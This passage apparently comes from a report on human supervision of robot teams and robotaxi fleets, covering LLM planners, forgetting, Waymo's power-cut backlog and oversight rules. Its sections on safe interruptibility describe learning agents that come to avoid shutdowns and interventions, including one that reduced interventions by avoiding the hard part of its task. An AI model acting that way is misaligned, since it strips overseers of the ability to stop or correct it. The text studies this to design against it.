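A forecast lets the supervisor start responding earlier. Walker and colleagues tested a display that used each robot's current direction and speed to draw where it would be up to 20 seconds later. With this display, people recovered about two-thirds of the targets they had lost to the delay. Their results did not differ significantly from those with no delay, although 21 people are too few to show that the two conditions were equal.

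A forecast this simple works best when the robots keep going straight. If a robot is turning to avoid a barrel, the display may show it crashing into the barrel and prompt the supervisor to stop it unnecessarily. Failing to predict a real collision is more dangerous. In Tempe, the software predicted for about four seconds that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that meaningful control over a swarm depends partly on how the display shows uncertainty. It leaves open how to present confidence scores so that they support people's judgement without replacing it.

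Slowing the robots down gives the supervisor more time and requires no prediction. With the five-second delay of a spoken order, the robot in the first example could stop within 6 metres if it drove no faster than about 1.1 metres per second. Searching a kilometre of tunnel would then take 15 minutes instead of 11. The robots could avoid some of the extra time by slowing down only near hazards or where the map is uncertain, but they would have to recognise those places first. Driving slowly also helps little if the supervisor spends the next minute watching another robot.

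A robot can also pause and wait for an answer when it is unsure. If it stops somewhere safe, the supervisor can take as long as they need, even for a slow conversation. But if five robots each paused 10 times an hour, answering the 50 requests at 15 seconds each would take up 21% of the supervisor's time, which reduces fan-out.

Stopping is not always safe either. A drone drains its battery while hovering, and a robot that stops in a narrow tunnel may trap the one behind it. A robot under a cracked roof would do better to back up to the last junction. Designers have to decide in advance what a safe pause means for each robot and place, and the robot has to identify which case applies. A robot that stops for every false alarm will also get little done and may cause accidents, which is the problem that led Uber to hold back its brakes.

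Changes to the supervisor's shift avoid some of these technical problems. Mackworth's results support shorter watches and regular breaks, and Uber's second operator left the person in the driver's seat free to concentrate on the road. Both changes require more money and staff. With a robot team, each handover also takes time, since the new supervisor must learn where every robot is and what it is doing before they can correct it quickly.

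## Do corrections last, and can learning weaken them?

Suppose a supervisor sees cracks in a roof and tells a search robot, "Stay out of the north corridor." The robot turns around, but an hour later a robot is in the north corridor again. At least four faults could explain this.

| Fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| The scope was unclear | The software applied the order to one robot or one trip, but the supervisor meant every robot for the whole mission |
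| The planner lost the order | Newer reports filled the LLM's input, and the order stopped affecting its plans |
| Later training erased the lesson | The policy had learned to avoid the corridor, then changed again when it trained on something else |
| The interruption taught something unintended | A second robot learned that the corridor was always free, because the supervisor kept sending the first one away |

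### Turning an order into a form

Each time an LLM planner plans, it receives one long text containing its instructions, the state of the robots and the conversation so far. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that when a person types a correction into this text, the LLM has to guess which robot it applies to and for how long, and that the correction loses influence as more text accumulates. Their system, SAI, replaces free-text messages with three types of form.

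| Type | Example | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs | When the supervisor cancels it or the affected job is finished |
| Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so treat it as most urgent | When the job is finished |
| Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | After a set number of planning cycles, or at the end of the mission |

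The system handles each form as follows:

1. A server checks that the form is complete. If the robot's number is missing, the server returns the form to the supervisor, and the planner never sees it.
2. The server stores the order. A newer order replaces an older one of the same type for the same robot or task.
3. Software sorts the stored orders, with constraints first, then priorities, then strategies. If two orders conflict, the higher type wins.
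4. The software puts this list at the very beginning of the planner's input, every time it plans. The planner can read the orders but has no means of changing them.
5. After each planning cycle, the software removes any orders that have expired.

"Stay out of the north corridor" would become a constraint on an area. The supervisor would also have to choose between a hard constraint, which the planner must never break, and a soft one, which it may break if no other plan works.

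The paper is inconsistent about how long constraints last. In one passage they last until the supervisor lifts them, but the algorithm also deletes them when the affected job is finished. Under the second rule, a robot might return to the cracked roof as soon as it finishes its current search.

A complete form can also be wrong. The server would reject an order with no robot number, but it would accept "robot 3" when the supervisor meant robot 2. Tran and colleagues also start with a completed form. If the supervisor speaks and an LLM fills in the form, the scope will still be a guess, although the supervisor could see it before the robots act on it.

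### Did the form help?

Tran and colleagues tested nine LLMs in eight simulated scenarios, running each combination five times. In the baseline, the LLM received only a description of the world. With SAI, it also received the relevant order before it began planning.

The baseline planner therefore never received the correction in any wording. The test shows whether LLMs use the extra information, but not whether a form works better than a plain sentence. It also gives little evidence on whether orders last, because Tran and colleagues did not measure how well the planners obeyed from one planning cycle to the next.

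Even with this advantage, the results were mixed. Of 71 usable comparisons in the published scores, success rose in 18, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. The average success rate rose from 81% to 85%, but nearly all of that gain came from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, and both averages are 85% without it.

SAI helped most when the planner lacked a crucial fact. In one scenario, a high-priority task was in a sealed room that no robot could reach. Four models that scored zero without SAI scored between 50% and 75% with it. Another scenario, in which an urgent task appeared partway through a mission, is closer to a live correction. Six models improved there with SAI, but two fell from 80%, one to 17% and the other to zero.

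The paper also reports that SAI cut the planner's input by up to 38%, but that figure comes from a scenario where GPT-4o's success rate fell from 100% to 57% with SAI. In the same scenario, DeepSeek-R1 reached its output limit before assigning any robots. Tran and colleagues excluded that result, but a supervisor would count it as a failure. Most of the nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may handle a list of standing orders better. Tran and colleagues advise designers to test their own model first, because neither a model's size nor its maker predicted whether SAI would help.

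### When later training erases a lesson

Storing an order only prevents the planner from dropping it. Training on new examples can still damage a lesson held in a robot's policy, because the network uses the same numbers to store old and new lessons. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) measured this in *RECALL* with a VLA that succeeded in 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated tasks. They chose five tasks it did badly and recorded an expert recovering from moments when the robot seemed unsure. They then trained the VLA in several ways.

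| Training | Five tasks with new recordings | Other five tasks | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| New recordings only | 0.4% | 56.4% | 28.4% |
| New recordings only, with much smaller changes to the network | 34.4% | 91.2% | 62.8% |
| New recordings mixed with the old data | 49.2% | 95.6% | 72.4% |

Training on the recoveries alone ruined performance even on the tasks they were meant to improve. Karli and Fitzgerald attribute this to the recoveries covering only a narrow set of difficult moments. Each recovery also begins partway through a task, so the robot may have lost the ability to start the task.

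The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old data into the new training. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested how much old data is needed, using a measure called negative backward transfer. Suppose a robot succeeds at task A 90% of the time after learning it, 80% after also learning B, and 70% after also learning C. Those last two rates are 10 and 20 points below the original 90%, so the score for A is their average drop, 15 points. The final figure is the average score over all tasks.

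Two VLAs that learned tasks one after another without replaying old data lost 56 to 76 points. When training kept a fifth of the old data, the results ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 7. With only 2% of the old data, they lost roughly 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for smaller networks trained from scratch. A little retraining could also restore skills the VLAs seemed to have lost. A robot that learned little has little to forget, so these losses need to be reported alongside the success rate.

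Forgetting can also make a robot harder to correct. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), training on expert examples of a few new tasks cut success on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%. After training on 30 examples of picking up a green cube, a robot relied more on what it saw and less on instructions. Teaching a robot one task thoroughly could therefore make it stop responding to a supervisor's next instruction.

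These experiments taught robots new tasks or recoveries, but learning from a supervisor's live corrections carries a similar risk. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), researchers made the original recordings inside a cage and the corrections outside it. Training on the corrections alone made the policy worse, partly because it picked up on this irrelevant difference. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) retrains the original model on old and new data together after each round of corrections, so that damage from one round can't carry over into the next.

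To check whether a correction has lasted, a designer can teach the robot something else, restart it, and put it back in the original situation without a reminder. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, suggests tests like this and warns that outdated corrections can interfere with new ones. For example, if robots were told to avoid the north corridor because its roof was unsafe, they should go back to searching it once engineers have propped up the roof.

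Removing a lesson can also be difficult. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) examined robots that learn from several users, where each recorded correction mixes the person's input with the robot's movement. One user's habits changed what the robot did, and therefore what the other users saw and corrected. Even after that user's corrections were deleted, traces of them remained in the other users' corrections, and no tested method recovered the policy the robot would have had without that user.

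### Learning to avoid the stop button

A robot that learns by trial and error may also learn from being interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns an average of 0.5 points, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days, although the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain.

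Orseau and Armstrong call a robot safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. The first of the two parts of their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in what the robot does, not as a result of what it chose. Suppose someone shuts a robot down while it is carrying a box. If its records show that it tried to carry the box and earned nothing, it will learn that carrying boxes is a bad idea. The records should instead show that it switched to a different action, "shut down".

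Second, the learning method must not let that forced action affect the value of earlier choices. Two standard methods differ on this. Both keep a table of values, Q(s, a), like the one in ECLAIR, and update it after each action:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the robot's next situation. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the robot actually takes next.

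Suppose the robot goes outside, where carrying a box is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4. Going outside earns nothing by itself, and γ is 0.9. The part of each formula in square brackets then comes to:

| | Dry day | Rain, with a shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sarsa | 9 | 3.6 | 6.3 |

If staying indoors is worth 7, the robot learns to go out under Q-learning but to stay in under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the formula with one the robot would have chosen under its own policy.

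Their proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, so it can't obey every interruption while it is learning. One of their rules makes it obey with a probability of 1 − c/log(t) at step t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the robot would obey about 86% of the time after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million, which is too unreliable for an emergency stop. A designer could make the stop absolute, but the guarantee would then no longer hold in places where someone always stops the robot.

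Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can be made safe in this way. They mention policy search, which adjusts the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. IPPO, which trains the agents in M3HF, is a policy search method.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), two learning methods had to land a simulated craft. Both learned to avoid interventions, one by landing successfully and the other by staying away from the ground. A drop in interventions could therefore mean that a robot has improved or that it has stopped attempting the difficult part of its job.

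### Why interrupting one robot affects the others

A robot in a team can learn from interruptions of other robots. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he is afraid of a collision. Both cars get more reward for going fast. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it learns to follow too closely because this stops Adam from braking. When Adam later needs to slow down for snow, he can't do so safely, even though his brake still works.

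The same thing can happen in a search team. Suppose robots A and B earn a point if they enter the same tunnel, where they can lift a beam together. On its own, B chooses the left tunnel 80% of the time, but the supervisor sends it to the right on half of all trips. Going left then succeeds for A on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of trips, and going right succeeds on 60%, so A learns to go right. When the supervisor stops redirecting B, going right will fail for A on 80% of trips.

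El Mhamdi and colleagues could not simply extend the earlier definition, because a robot in a team has no single best policy while its teammates are still changing theirs. Their alternative, dynamic safe interruptibility, has two requirements:

- The robots must keep trying every action in every situation, however often people interrupt them.
- Interruptions must not change what a robot learns from a given action in a given situation.

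In symbols, the second requirement is

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, s, a)

where Qₜ stands for all the robots' current tables and θ is the probability that a robot obeys an interruption. This protects each update but not the final result. Interruptions can still make some situations more common than others and so push the team towards one habit when several would have worked.

Robots that record the whole team's actions can meet the definition if they use a rule such as Q-learning. Robot A would learn that "both left" earns a point and "A left, B right" earns nothing, and both facts are true regardless of who chose B's direction. But the number of combinations to learn grows quickly with team size.

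Robots that record only their own actions fail the test, even with Q-learning. To pass, they must discard every step in which anyone interrupted any robot. In the tunnel example, this leaves only the trips on which B chose for itself, and A correctly learns to go left. Every robot needs a signal when a teammate is interrupted, and that signal may not get through in a tunnel with poor radio. The proof also assumes that each robot knows the full situation and that the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Search robots see only part of the situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

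Discarding every step in which any robot is interrupted loses a larger share of the team's experience as the team grows. If the supervisor interrupts each robot independently in 5% of steps, a team of five can keep 77% of its experience, but a team of 30 can keep only 21%.

Throwing away the data from interrupted actions can also create a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that their method avoids this bias when interruptions depend only on the situation and the robots' actions, and not on how those actions turn out. But a supervisor may step in because an action is turning out badly. Suppose a robot crosses a wet ramp 100 times and slips 20 times, and the supervisor stops it during 15 of the slips. If the software throws away those 15 crossings, the robot's records contain 5 slips in 85 crossings, so the risk of slipping looks like 6% instead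 of 20%.

### What does silence mean?

Safe interruptibility is meant to keep robots from learning anything from an interruption. Many systems that learn from people instead treat an intervention as a sign that the robot did something wrong. Some also learn from the absence of an intervention. *MILE* (2025) describes earlier methods that give some weight to whatever the robot did while the person left it alone, and objects that none of them models why the person chose not to step in.

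With a team, the person may not have chosen at all. Suppose a supervisor divides their time equally among five robots and corrects every bad choice they see. One of the robots makes 100 choices, 20 of them bad.

| | Good choices | Bad choices |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor is watching this robot | 16, left alone | 4, corrected |
| Supervisor is watching another robot | 64, left alone | 16, left alone |

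If the software treats silence as approval, it learns from 4 corrections of the bad behaviour and 16 approvals of it. If it counts silence as approval only while the supervisor is watching this robot, it gets 4 corrections and no false approvals, but it loses 64 good examples. It would also need a record of where the supervisor was looking, such as which camera view was open. Even then, the supervisor may have one robot's view open while thinking about another robot.

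The simplest way to avoid false approvals is not to copy uninterrupted behaviour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, describes a method that trains only on the actions people took during takeovers and leaves out the first moments of each, when the person may still be hesitating. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, compromised by giving corrections the highest weight and unattended behaviour a low one. It reduced that low weight to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, when the robot was probably already going wrong.

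Ignoring everything outside the takeovers can make training less effective, though. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) tested both approaches on folding a box and hanging up a jacket. It reports that average progress through the tasks rose from 7% to 80% over two rounds of corrections when training kept the whole of each corrected attempt, and that training on the takeovers alone did worse. If an attempt succeeds, that is better evidence that the robot acted well outside the takeovers than the fact that the supervisor didn't step in.

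The moment when a person steps in is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people to train models of what people value. Models built on the assumption that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in were good at predicting when people would intervene. Comparing the corrected movement with the robot's original plan was a better way to infer what the person wanted. But a supervisor with five robots may intervene late because they have only just looked back at that robot, and the software would then misjudge when the trouble began.

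Corrections can also be poor examples. *Q-OIL* (2026) analysed about 40,000 steps of human intervention and found that they were worse than ordinary demonstrations, and that the fully trained policy often preferred different actions with higher estimated value. A robot that drifts away from a correction may therefore have found a better way to do the job or forgotten the lesson, and a designer has to test it to find out which.

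### Does giving a reason help?

Giving a reason with an order could show which robots it applies to and for how long. "Stay out of the north corridor, the roof is cracked" applies to every robot until somebody repairs the roof, while "Stay out, robot 3 is turning around" applies for a minute. A reason could also show whether a robot should learn from an interruption. It should learn from "You were about to hit the barrel" but not from "It's raining." Reasons wouldn't help when a person says nothing, and they would protect against forgetting only if the system stored them somewhere that training can't overwrite.

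*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tested parts of this with simulated robots that used language to work out which features of a scene mattered. One robot had to carry coffee without passing over a laptop or a phone, so it needed to learn to avoid electronic devices in general. The system learned what the user wanted after one or two corrections and still performed well on earlier scenes as corrections accumulated. The methods it was compared with needed more corrections and got worse over time.

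*OopsieRecover* (2026) gave its system one correction per round with a description of what the correction meant, while a rival method received ten interventions per round without descriptions. With three to six described corrections for each task, the system learned behaviour that carried over to new situations. But the two methods learn in different ways, so the descriptions may not account for the whole difference.

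QuickLAP came closer to isolating the effect of words. People taught a simulated car more accurately with steering and speech than with steering alone, but their remarks mostly told the car what to do or avoid, not why. SAI's forms have a space for the supervisor's reason, but the reason doesn't affect an order's scope or expiry, and Tran and colleagues did not test whether filling it in changed the plans. A direct test would give identical robots the same corrections, with reasons for only some of them, then check which robots still behaved correctly a week later in a corridor they had never searched.

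## What do fleets in service show, and what do the rules require?

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours and used a handful of robots. Robotaxi companies run thousands of cars on public streets, with remote staff to help them. The US military is paying companies to build software that would let one person direct a mixed fleet by voice. Much of the public information about both comes from the organisations involved, so it is more reliable on how they intend supervision to work than on how well it works.

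### Cars that ask questions

Companies that run driverless vehicles distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. A 2023 industry guideline allows a remote assistant to give a vehicle information or advice, while the vehicle's software decides whether and how to act on it. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), staff at the truck company Aurora can advise a truck about an unusual road closure but cannot steer or brake it. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should still be able to do something safe, such as pull off the freeway.

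Waymo, the robotaxi company in the same group as Google, works in a similar way. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote staff do not continuously watch any car or group of cars. When a car sends a request, an agent answers it and is then available to the next car. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted in Blaze Media's *Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its driverless taxis* (2026), said agents mostly answer multiple-choice questions. They can also suggest a lane or a path.

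Waymo says in a letter to Senator Edward Markey that a car may request help even when it could confidently carry on, and that it keeps control of its own driving while it waits. It also says that the "vast majority" of requests resolve themselves before an agent answers. If so, most requests are precautions and cause little disruption on an ordinary day.

The agents are on call, an arrangement that doesn't fit neatly into either kind of loop. They are not in the loop, because the cars can usually proceed without approval, and nobody monitors each car, as a person on the loop is supposed to do. Being on call spares the agents from watching for rare failures, a job people do badly, but it relies on the car to detect when it needs help.

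A car won't request help with a problem it hasn't detected. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to more encounters with construction zones.

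Other companies give their staff different powers. Zoox's staff monitor its fleet as well as answering requests. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has never used the tool outside training.

All of these companies say that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car waited to follow an agent's suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the industry from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a case in which this safeguard failed. The NTSB found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it points to a weakness in the design.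 A car can check a suggested path against a cyclist it has detected, but it is harder to check an answer when the car asked because it was unsure what it was seeing.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars for each agent. The company gave the Senate the agent and fleet counts but kept its operator-to-vehicle ratios and the frequency of help requests from cars confidential.

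The figure of 43 cars per agent includes parked cars, and the 70 agents include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the police, so the figure is not a fan-out. It also does not show how busy the agents were. At 30 seconds per answer, 43 cars would take up all of one agent's time if each car asked once every 21.5 minutes, but only 18% of it if each asked once every two hours.

Waymo's other figures give a rough upper limit on the time its agents spend on each ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides in that time. If the agents did nothing else, they could spend an average of 1 minute 46 seconds on each ride.

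Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned refused to say how often staff intervene. Without the number of requests and the time each one takes, nobody outside the companies can work out how much spare capacity the staff have. The office also treats frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than the companies claim. This slightly overstates the case, because a car may often request help in situations it could have handled without it.

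The same report emphasizes latency, the time a signal takes to travel between a car and an agent. Waymo's median one-way latency is 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. Research cited in the report suggests that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An extra tenth of a second matters much less when a person needs several seconds to look at a scene and answer a question. When the system failed in December 2025, the important delay was the cars' wait for an agent.

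### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed answers and added to the congestion.

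Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors that the cars had coped fairly well at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco. By evening, more of them were reaching dark traffic signals, and their requests for checks were overloading the system.

City officials, citing Waymo's data, said there had been nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is consistent with Waymo's figure of 7,000, because a car can cross several dark junctions and then block another. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (quoted in Axios, 2026, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*).

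In one of those instances, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the company paused its service at 6 p.m., but its chief executive did not confirm this in the text exchange until after 8:24 p.m.

City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo to report what the stalled cars were blocking. They called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

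Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Each car was following a cautious rule that made it send a request before crossing. One request delays a car by a few seconds, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, the waiting cars block the streets.

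### When every car asks at once

An example shows why a system can handle ordinary days easily and still fail in a power cut. Suppose 3,000 cars each have a 1% chance of asking a question in any minute, and the staff can answer 50 questions a minute. If the cars ask independently, about 30 questions arrive per minute on average, and the number exceeds 50 in fewer than one minute in a thousand, so the staffing looks more than sufficient.

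Now suppose a power cut raises the chance to 10% for the 500 cars in one city. The average becomes

2,500 × 0.01 + 500 × 0.10 = 75 questions a minute

The backlog grows by 25 questions a minute. After an hour, 1,500 questions are waiting, which is half an hour's work for the entire staff. Only a sixth of the cars had to behave differently to cause this. In practice, some cars would resolve their problems without help and shorten the queue, but others would get stuck behind stalled cars and send questions too.

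A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others that day. Clearing the street may then require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. An agent responding to one car's request may not know that the car behind has been waiting longer, or that a third car is blocking them both.

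Hiring more agents would help, but agents kept getting much the same question, and one decision about traffic lights that had lost power could have answered hundreds of requests. In a step towards such fleet-wide decisions, Waymo said it would give all its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the lights are out. It also said it would revise confirmation rules that dated from its early deployment. But a decision for the whole fleet is riskier, because a wrong answer would send every car into a junction at once.

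Zoox also limits the number of questions. It says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis, call in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. In San Francisco, Waymo paused its service only after the queue had affected the streets. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, the researcher behind the earlier drone experiment and a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations. Backup staff would be most useful if they kept a separate line open for the fire service.

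KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that at a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives did not accept that the number or location of its agents would be a problem in a future emergency. The revised rules may well reduce the number of questions in the next power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would raise different questions, which the company would also have to anticipate.

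### Do the cars learn from the answers?

An agent's answer changes what one car does now, but it is unclear whether it also affects how any car drives later. Waymo says in its letter that it logs all interactions and audits them regularly, but does not mention using the answers to train its driving software. Aurora says it reviews recordings of remote assistance sessions to improve its product. That could mean engineers study the recordings and rewrite a rule, or the recordings become training data.

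The update after the power cut changed the fleet's behaviour, but it came from engineers who had studied the whole event. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that an agent's words taught the cars anything. Multiple-choice answers would also leave out most of the information that makes language useful for teaching. "Yes, proceed" doesn't include the reason for the agent's approval, which could be that the junction was clear or that another driver had given way.

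### One operator and a mixed fleet

In January 2026, the US military opened a competition, with up to $100 million in awards for companies, for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for a fleet of different vehicles. The competition runs in stages called sprints, and a company that fails one cannot enter the next.

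According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, the aim is for an ordinary service member to direct a group of air, ground and water vehicles without special training. That is more ambitious than the OFFSET exercise, whose commanders had spent years helping to develop their system and had a support crew.

The guidance for companies includes sample orders such as "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left," which asks for a diagonal formation. Even in an order this short, software could easily transcribe "one to five" as "one, two, five" and leave two vehicles behind. Another sample order tells vehicles to hold their position and save battery power unless a threat crosses a certain line. The operator makes this decision in advance, but the software may have to judge what counts as a threat later, when the operator is busy or out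 of contact.

Companies also have to plan for lost contact. The orchestrator must work over an intermittent connection and show the operator realistically which vehicles are reachable and what they are doing, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is one of the most useful requirements in the guidance, because an operator who sees a boat at its last known position on a map may believe they can still stop it, even though a stop order would not reach it.

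The first phase of the Pentagon's drone swarm competition covered only software, with live vehicles to follow, according to a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition*. Later stages include sharing information about targets and eventually "launch to termination". At least two of the selected bids included an open-source OpenAI model. Unnamed people familiar with the plans said the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting or operating the drones.

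Some defence officials quoted in the report wanted to limit generative AI to translation for that reason. The limit is sensible, but translation software with no authority over weapons could still send a valid order to the wrong group. In Ameri and colleagues' drone test, the software identified the correct action far more often than the correct drone or team.

The department announced on 19 November 2026 that the programme was advancing (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators had tested the entries live to see whether each one reduced the operator's workload and could connect different kinds of vehicle. The department plans to publish the results when the competition ends.

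The announcement included no workload scores, error rates or fleet sizes. A navy official said the programme was building capabilities that "cut operator workload", but without results this only describes what the department hopes to buy. Useful results would compare the same mission run with different numbers of vehicles, and include the time operators spent repeating or cancelling misunderstood orders.

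The public descriptions also cover only commands and don't mention learning from operators' words. It is unclear from them whether an operator who says "You should have waited for the boats" would change anything on the next mission.

### What the rules ask for

Three sets of rules bear on this kind of supervision, though none was written mainly for robot teams that take spoken orders.

| Rule | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
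|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws |
| EU Regulation 2023/1230 | Machinery, including mobile machines that work without a driver | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | In force, in a version from January 2023 |

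Article 14 requires designers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Under the Act, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

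These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, moved them to the dates in the table.

The machinery regulation is more relevant to the search team in a tunnel. It requires autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a "supervisory function" through which a person can receive information remotely. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and warn them of present or approaching dangers that need their intervention. The supervisor may use it only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area directly or through a device such as a camera. The machine must not be able to operate when the function is inactive.

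Read literally, the regulation would rule out some of the behaviour that makes search robots useful. A robot that lost its radio connection deep in a tunnel could not keep searching and report back later. An instruction such as "Go left around the barrel" goes beyond stopping, starting or moving to safety, so a designer would have to handle it through another control function and show that this is safe too. The regulation requires a human supervisor but gives that person narrow powers. Those limits make sense in a warehouse, where a remote supervisor might drive a machine into someone the camera can't see.

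Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The wording is deliberately flexible. A person must judge how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and whether that use is lawful, but doesn't have to control the weapon by hand or approve every shot.

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who chooses the target. In one experiment described by Breaking Defense, an operator was in the loop mainly to designate the targets for four drones, while software handled the details.

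The directive also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon can't complete an attack as its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive this in urgent cases. The defence law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the military to tell Congress about any waiver.

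The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it may not apply to an orchestrator that only repositions unarmed boats. An orchestrator that runs a mission from launch to attack would be much harder to exclude.

### A power to stop that comes too late

A stop button can meet a formal requirement and still be useless to the supervisor. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, delays from unnoticed problems lasted minutes on average, so supervisors could hardly have relied on the 30-second veto in one version of the software.

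None of the three rules sets a minimum warning time or a maximum number of machines per person. The machinery regulation requires a warning, and the Uber car in Tempe gave one 0.2 seconds before impact. A regulator could reasonably say that an alert that late doesn't warn anybody of a danger that "needs intervention", and that it also fails Article 14's requirement for effective oversight. But designers would find it easier to meet a numerical limit, or at least pass a required test, than to guess what a regulator will accept after a crash.

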